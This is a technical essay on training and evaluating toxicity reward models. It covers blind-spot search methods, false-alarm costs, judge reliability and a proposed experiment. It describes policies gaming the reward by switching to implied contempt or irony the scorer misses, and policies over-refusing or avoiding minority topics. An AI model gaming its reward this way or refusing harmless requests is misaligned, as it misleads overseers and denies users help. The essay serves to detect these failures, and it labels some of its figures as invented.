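A reward model will have blind spots that nobody anticipated, however carefully a developer chooses its training pairs. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for these blind spots. To find bad responses that score too high, they train a language model on reversed preferences so that it writes bad responses. At each step, they pick one of its most likely next tokens that raises the reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find good responses that score too low, they start from a well-behaved model and pick tokens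 that lower the reward.

They run this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, and keep a new response only if the reward model misranks it against the original alternative. They then add these responses to the training data with the correct ranking and retrain the model. For HH-RLHF, this increased the dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs.

Retraining made the reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less so to capitalised harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a related safety dataset. None of these tests involved implied contempt, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim robustness to paraphrases in a different style.

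The method might still suit the problem well. The pairs with the lowest loss in a toxicity dataset would often be those with an obvious insult on one side. A search for a higher-scoring version of the insult could turn up a veiled insult that the scorer fails to detect. But it could also turn up a harmless sentence, and labelling that as rejected would train the reward model to penalise harmless text. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether their generated responses were still good or bad as intended. For implicit toxicity, people would need to check the responses before retraining, which the method allows.

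*SAFER*, a method from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), works on the preference data instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's internal activity. This network breaks the activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 16,384 features, they looked for those that were much more active on chosen responses than on rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how relevant these were to safety, and 32 remained. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

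Shi and colleagues then used the features to score all of the roughly 102,000 preference pairs, and removed those in which the chosen response looked least safe relative to the rejected one. They measured the effect on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Removing the worst 4% and retraining raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively. Larger cuts gave no further improvement, probably because they removed rare borderline cases that the model needed.

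This could damage the clean look-alikes. A chosen response that quotes an insult to reject it may activate a feature for discriminatory content, which would put the pair near the bottom of the ranking. Many of the safe-side features also correspond to refusing harmful requests, so the method could favour pairs that reinforce the refusal shortcut. And if the reward model has no internal feature for implied contempt, SAFER can't find pairs whose chosen response contains it. A developer could use the ranking to choose which pairs people reread, and delete only those they find to be mislabelled.

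### What it costs to penalise implicit toxicity

A scorer that checks for implied meaning will sometimes detect it where there is none. Suppose a policy generates 10,000 responses, of which 200 (2%) are implicitly toxic. A scorer with 80% recall penalises 160 of these. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 clean responses, it penalises another 490. Only 160 of the 650 penalised responses, about 25%, are toxic.

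The next table shows how this share changes with the scorer's false-positive rate and with how common implicit toxicity is. Recall stays at 80%.

| Responses that are implicitly toxic | Toxic share of penalised responses, 5% false positives | Toxic share, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 29% |

As training makes toxic responses rarer, a larger share of the penalties falls on clean text. This matters more because errors tend to cluster. If they were random, a toxic response would still be 16 times as likely to be penalised as a clean one. But suppose 500 of the clean responses discuss prejudice and 300 of the 490 false alarms fall on them. The scorer then penalises 60% of those responses and only 2% of the other clean ones, and the policy learns to avoid the subject.

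Such clustering is likely because reward models already tend to give lower scores to the names of minority groups. Two older language models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, had a similar weakness. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that they flagged many benign posts in *Latent Hatred* and SBIC because the posts mentioned sensitive groups or topics. GPT-3.5 did not show this oversensitivity. Llama 2 and Mixtral didn't show it on ToxiGen either, even though its benign statements also name minority groups, so the mention of a group can't be the whole explanation.

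People who report or challenge discrimination are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they often have to repeat what someone said. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that language models often confused mentioning harmful words with using them, and so classified counter-speech as hate. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. A developer can put the same explanation in the written policy given to a judge.

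Satire has a related problem. A comic monologue by a pompous inspector who blames Dorvans for the weather may consist entirely of anti-Dorvan remarks, even though it mocks the inspector. A scorer can detect this only if the prompt or the rest of the piece makes the joke clear. A policy that loses reward for such pieces may stop writing them or add a disclaimer to each one.

Dialect can also affect the score when the meaning is the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models' accuracy in matching human preferences was about 4% lower on average for African American Language than for mainstream English. The models often gave the dialect lower scores and steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user wrote in the dialect.

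More recent results show that a fixed correction wouldn't solve this. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), every reward model tested preferred African American English on some tasks and standard English on others. Words found only in African American English scored higher on their own than words found only in standard English, so checking single words would have missed the penalties on full responses. A developer has to compare scores for complete responses with the same content in both dialects, on each kind of task.

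The same applies to other sources of false alarms. Muhamad and Sari recommend reporting error rates by group and checking harmless mentions of identities separately. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) counts GPT-4o's false alarms separately for benign comments with and without offensive terms, which helps show whether a scorer is reacting to offensive words or to the comment's topic.

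Graded penalties can reduce the harm from the remaining false alarms. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training in which the penalty for an unsafe output depends on its severity, while outputs that comply with the policy earn reward for being helpful. In the example with 650 penalised responses, equal penalties put 75% of the total penalty on clean text. If false alarms receive 30% of the full penalty on average and toxic responses receive 70%, clean text's share falls to 57%. Graded penalties help only if the scorer tends to assign lower confidence or lower severity when it is wrong.

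Severity and certainty need separate treatment. A call to cancel Dorvans' work permits deserves a much larger penalty than a doubtful joke does. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals on five levels, from a direct answer to a response that blocks even safe requests or scolds the user. A similar scale for contempt could run from a mild dig to a denial of people's rights.

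GRPO can undo this grading because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. When only one response in the group is penalised, a small penalty then counts as much as a large one. A developer can keep the effect of a small penalty small, such as one for a doubtful joke, by dropping that division or adding a helpfulness score that varies between responses.

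## Testing whether the reward has been gamed

The safety score rises during training whether the policy is becoming less hostile or just switching to hostility that the reward model misses. To tell these apart, a developer needs a *judge*, meaning a classifier, language model or person that measures toxicity and did not supply the reward. The table lists five checks in the order a developer would run them, with the pattern that signals each failure.

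| Check | Warning pattern | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy on held-out pairs, by form | About 50% on one form | The reward model can't detect that form |
| | Well below 50% on one form | It scores that form above clean text |
| Toxicity of outputs by form, at several training steps | Explicit abuse falls while another form rises | The policy is replacing one form with another |
| Reward plotted against an independent judge | Reward rises while judged toxicity levels off or rises | Training has gone past the point where the reward is reliable |
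| Refusals and usefulness on harmless prompts | Toxicity falls, but so does usefulness | The policy avoids toxicity by not answering |
| Human reading of the highest-scoring outputs | Sarcastic praise, stock phrases, refusals with a sly remark attached | The reward model relies on a shortcut |

### Running the checks

Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's failure on implicit toxicity. If 92% of the held-out pairs are explicit, the model can rank 95% of all pairs correctly while doing no better than chance on the implicit ones. About 200 pairs of each form are enough to detect this, because the standard error is then about 3.5 percentage points.

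Reward model errors on high-scoring responses are especially important because training moves the policy towards those responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that are wrong about different parts of the quality range. When the errors are in the high-reward region, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence from the starting model, then collapse as the divergence grows. A developer can check for these errors by measuring the reward model's accuracy separately on pairs in which both responses score highly.

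For the second check, the developer saves the policy at several training steps and runs each version on the same prompts. The developer then measures the share of all outputs that contain implied contempt. Measuring it as a share of toxic outputs would be misleading, because that share rises whenever explicit abuse falls, even if the policy produces no more implied contempt than before. Average scores can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a model whose mean toxicity was only about 0.3 although some of its outputs were highly toxic, and shows one model giving two quite different responses in repeated tests.

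The third check depends heavily on the choice of judge. In the earlier worked example, Reward C penalised explicit abuse but gave implied contempt a small bonus. The next table shows how its optimal policy changes as the KL penalty weakens.

| KL from starting model | Average reward | Toxic according to an explicit-only judge | Toxic in either form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.25 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.45 | −0.23 | 14% | 82% |
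| 0.84 | 0.34 | 2% | 83% |
| 0.98 | 0.44 | Under 0.1% | 89% |
| 1.07 | 0.48 | Under 0.1% | 96% |

A developer using the judge that detects only explicit toxicity would see steady improvement. A judge that detects both explicit and implicit toxicity would show toxicity falling a little and then rising above its starting level.

Experiments with other rewards have produced similar curves. Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that this model's score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Wang and colleagues' survey reports similar declines for DPO at higher KL, so the same check applies to DPO, with its implicit score in place of the reward.

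A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through two flawed rewards. The first overrates outputs that are rare at the start, and the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common. Under a restricted kind of optimisation, the true reward still reaches 0.60 with the first flawed reward but falls to 0.04 with the second. Overrating implied contempt could be a flaw of the second kind if the starting model already writes a lot of it.

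The fourth check keeps a developer from mistaking an increase in refusals for less toxic answers. Suppose 10% of replies are toxic before training and 5% afterwards, but half of the later replies are refusals. Among the replies that answer the user, 10% are still toxic. The harmless prompts should include some that name minority groups, quote an insult or use a dialect, because needless refusals tend to be more common on such prompts. Counting repeated replies also helps, and would have caught the chatbot that kept asking users what they meant.

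Finally, people should read perhaps 100 of the trained policy's highest-scoring outputs along with their prompts. They should also read a random sample and the outputs on which the reward model and the judge disagree most.

### Why the judge needs different training data

Two classifiers with different names can share the same blind spots, and a developer can unknowingly use the same classifier to provide the reward and to evaluate the result. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial that later researchers have followed, takes its reward from a classifier built in the DynaHate project. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists the same classifier as its default.

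The tutorial's evaluation script, *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023), loads a different classifier. That classifier detects offensive text in Danish, according to Alexandra Institute's model card, *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, but the tutorial's models generate English text.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, kept the same reward and Danish judge and added two more judges. They tested ways to make training more efficient by ignoring sampled outputs that would push the model's weights in an unhelpful direction. They trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, with PPO on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using five random seeds for each method. They scored each final model's continuations of 500 held-out prompts with four classifiers.

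| Classifier | Role | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate classifier | Reward, and one of the four judges | Hate speech aimed at groups, including posts written to fool a classifier |
| Danish classifier | Main judge | Danish Facebook comments |
| RoBERTa toxicity classifier | Additional judge | English comments from three Jigsaw competitions |
| toxic-bert | Additional judge | Jigsaw's toxic comments |

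The two methods that filtered outputs at every small training step ended with roughly a tenth of standard PPO's toxicity under all four judges when they used expected reward to decide which outputs to ignore. This is fairly good evidence that they didn't just find open abuse that the reward classifier missed. If they had, the other judges would probably have given them worse scores than standard PPO.

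The agreement doesn't show what happened to implicit toxicity. The two English judges were trained on Jigsaw's comments, which are mostly explicit. Their data also overlap, because s-nlp's *roberta toxicity classifier* was trained on about two million comments from all three Jigsaw competitions. The Danish judge is no better suited to detecting implicit toxicity, since DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection* defines "offensive" as containing profanity or insult. Only the DynaHate classifier was trained on a substantial mixture of explicit and implicit toxicity, but it also supplied the reward being tested.

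After standard PPO, the average toxicity probability was 0.20% according to the reward classifier, 0.85% according to toxic-bert and 6.98% according to the Danish classifier. The 35-fold gap between the first and last figures looks like gaming, but it could have other causes. The reward classifier is designed to detect abuse of groups, so it may give low scores to profanity that the Danish classifier counts as toxic. The Danish classifier may also be inaccurate on English text. Testing it on a few hundred English sentences labelled by people would show how reliable it is.

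### Language models as judges

Modern language models may recognise implied contempt better than these classifiers, but asking several of them adds less evidence than it seems to. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI compared 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.60. A standard formula converts $k$ judges with average correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

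$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

These three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote matched the dataset's labels 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual judges. Adding three Gemini models and five smaller open models raised the majority vote's agreement with the labels to 71% and the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.1.

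Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to detecting implied remarks. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

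A judge can also favour particular models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have given the same one, which inflates the scores of models from the same provider. The paper recommends checking each pairing of model and judge against known answers. Comparisons of training data need the same precaution. Suppose a judge catches 90% of explicit abuse and 40% of implied contempt. If two policies are each toxic 10% of the time, one always explicitly and the other always implicitly, the judge will report rates of 9% and 4%.

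A judge's verdicts may not be stable either. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine leading models whether each of 100 difficult statements from ToxiGen was toxic, then challenged their answers for up to ten turns. The table gives the average share of yes-or-no verdicts that changed.

| Pressure on the judge | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 18.8% |
| A counterargument | 14.4% |
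| An appeal to expert authority | 16.7% |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagree | 25.1% |
| Another language model that adapts its arguments | 68.6% |

Across the five datasets with known labels, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% of those under adaptive persuasion. The study had no human comparison, and people might also waver on such statements. The selection of difficult statements also matters, since verdicts changed 5 to 13 points less often under scripted pressure on an ordinary sample from another safety dataset.

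Most evaluations ask a judge model once and don't challenge its verdict. Without such a challenge, 2% to 9% of verdicts still changed, depending on the model, when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. Initial disagreement among the nine models was the best predictor of an unstable verdict. A developer can therefore have people review the outputs on which a panel of models disagrees, though this will miss errors that all the models share.

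### When people and classifiers part ways

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) showed how a useful judge can become misleading as a model improves. The study reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, far behind current ones, by filtering its training data, filtering its outputs and steering its generation. With the strongest combinations of these methods, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt was toxic, as scored by Perspective, fell from 44% to 1%.

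For each setting, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations. Their ratings confirmed that the detoxification methods reduced toxicity on average. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. With the strongest methods, people judged most of these high-scoring continuations non-toxic. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

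Part of the explanation is that most flags are false alarms once toxic text is rare, as calculated earlier. Further training against such a score would mainly remove harmless text about minority groups. Welbl and colleagues already found signs of this damage when they filtered the training data. The model became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but especially text about women and ethnic minorities and tweets in African American English.

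Welbl and colleagues' sampling is better suited to finding false alarms than missed contempt. To get enough toxic examples, they oversampled continuations with high Perspective scores and corrected for this when they calculated averages. Implied contempt that Perspective misses would be among the low-scoring outputs, so people have to read plenty of those as well. The researchers also called for a separate test set for each kind of toxicity.

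### The missing experiment

These checks can expose a bad reward model, but they can't show whether the form of its training examples caused the problem. That would require a direct comparison of reward models trained on different forms of examples, which nobody appears to have published.

The experiment needs five reward models that differ only in the rejected responses they are trained on: explicit abuse, implied remarks, hostile irony, loaded framing, or an equal mix of all four. The simplest way to match these responses is to start with one set of prompts and clean responses, then have the same model write four hostile versions of each clean response. Like the Dorvan sentences, all four versions express the same opinion about the same group at about the same length. Annotators rate their severity, and the researchers drop any set of four whose ratings differ much. Each prompt must include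 the facts and context readers need to recognise irony or a misleading omission.

Every reward model starts from the same base model and gets the same number of pairs. Each reward model, combined with the same helpfulness reward, then trains a copy of the same policy. The researchers should compare the policies at the same measured KL divergence because, even with the same penalty $\beta$, a reward model whose scores are more spread out will push its policy further. They should repeat both stages of training with several random seeds.

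Finally, people label each output as clean or as one of the four forms, without knowing which policy wrote it. The test prompts should involve groups that never appeared in the reward data, so that a policy can't do well just by avoiding certain names. The invented figures below show one possible result, as percentages of outputs.

| Reward trained on | Explicit | Implied | Ironic | Framed | Needless refusals |
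|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety reward | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Explicit | 1 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Implied | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Ironic | 7 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Framed | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Mixed | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

In this example, training on explicit abuse nearly eliminates it, but implied contempt rises. Training on implied remarks also reduces explicit abuse, which suggests that the reward model learned something about meaning. Different results would call for different training data.

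| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All forms fall about equally, whatever the training form | Form matters little, and a developer can use the cheapest examples |
| Each reward reduces only its own form | The training set needs examples of every form |
| Explicit training makes another form more common | Explicit examples alone can make part of the problem worse |
| Implied training reduces explicit abuse, but not the reverse | Extra money is best spent on implied examples |
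| Mixed training does worse on each form than training on that form alone | A quarter of the pairs may be too few, so the next test is a larger mixed set |
| Toxicity falls mainly where refusals rise | The comparison has to be repeated at equal usefulness |

The experiment can also measure how easily a policy games each reward. Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so the researchers would record the KL divergence at which human-rated toxicity stops falling while the reward continues to rise. A reward is harder to game if this happens at a higher KL divergence.

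### How many outputs and training runs

Suppose people label 500 outputs from each of two policies and find that 10% are toxic in one case and 5% in the other. If the outputs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{500} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{500}} \approx 0.017.$$

The gap of 0.05 is therefore about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Smaller effects need more outputs to detect. The rise in implied contempt from 10% to 13% in the invented grid would be only 1.5 standard errors. For a rarer form, such as irony at 3% under one policy and 1.5% under the other, reaching three standard errors takes about 1,750 outputs per policy.

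Hugging Face's tutorial shows how easily a small test can mislead. It reports the mean and standard deviation of toxicity on 400 samples. Mean toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for GPT-Neo-2.7B, a drop of about five standard errors, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for the larger GPT-J-6B, which is less than one standard error.

Sampling many outputs from each prompt weakens the evidence, because some prompts provoke hostility far more than others. The formula for correlated judges also applies here. If the 500 outputs are 20 replies to each of 25 prompts, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much evidence as 75 independent outputs. The three standard errors fall to 1.2. Giving both policies the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt recovers some of the lost precision, but 500 different prompts with one reply each would be better.

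An unreliable judge has a similar effect. If 5% of the judge's verdicts flip at random, the measured rates become 14% and 9.5%, and the gap between them falls to 2.2 standard errors.

Sampling more outputs can't make up for too few training runs. With one run per reward, the 500 outputs describe only that run, and another seed might have given a different result. In *Dr. Post-Training*, the Danish judge's average for one variant was 7.99%, with a standard error of 2.26 points over five seeds, so individual runs must have varied by about 5 points, compared with about 1 point for standard PPO.

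Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 3 percentage points. With one run per reward, the gap between 10% and 5% is only 1.1 standard errors. Spreading the same 500 outputs over five runs raises the gap to 2.0 standard errors, and spreading them over ten raises it to 2.3. The grid also allows 40 comparisons between pairs of rewards, counting each form separately. If the rewards did not really differ, about two of the 40 comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers should choose their main comparison before they see the labels.
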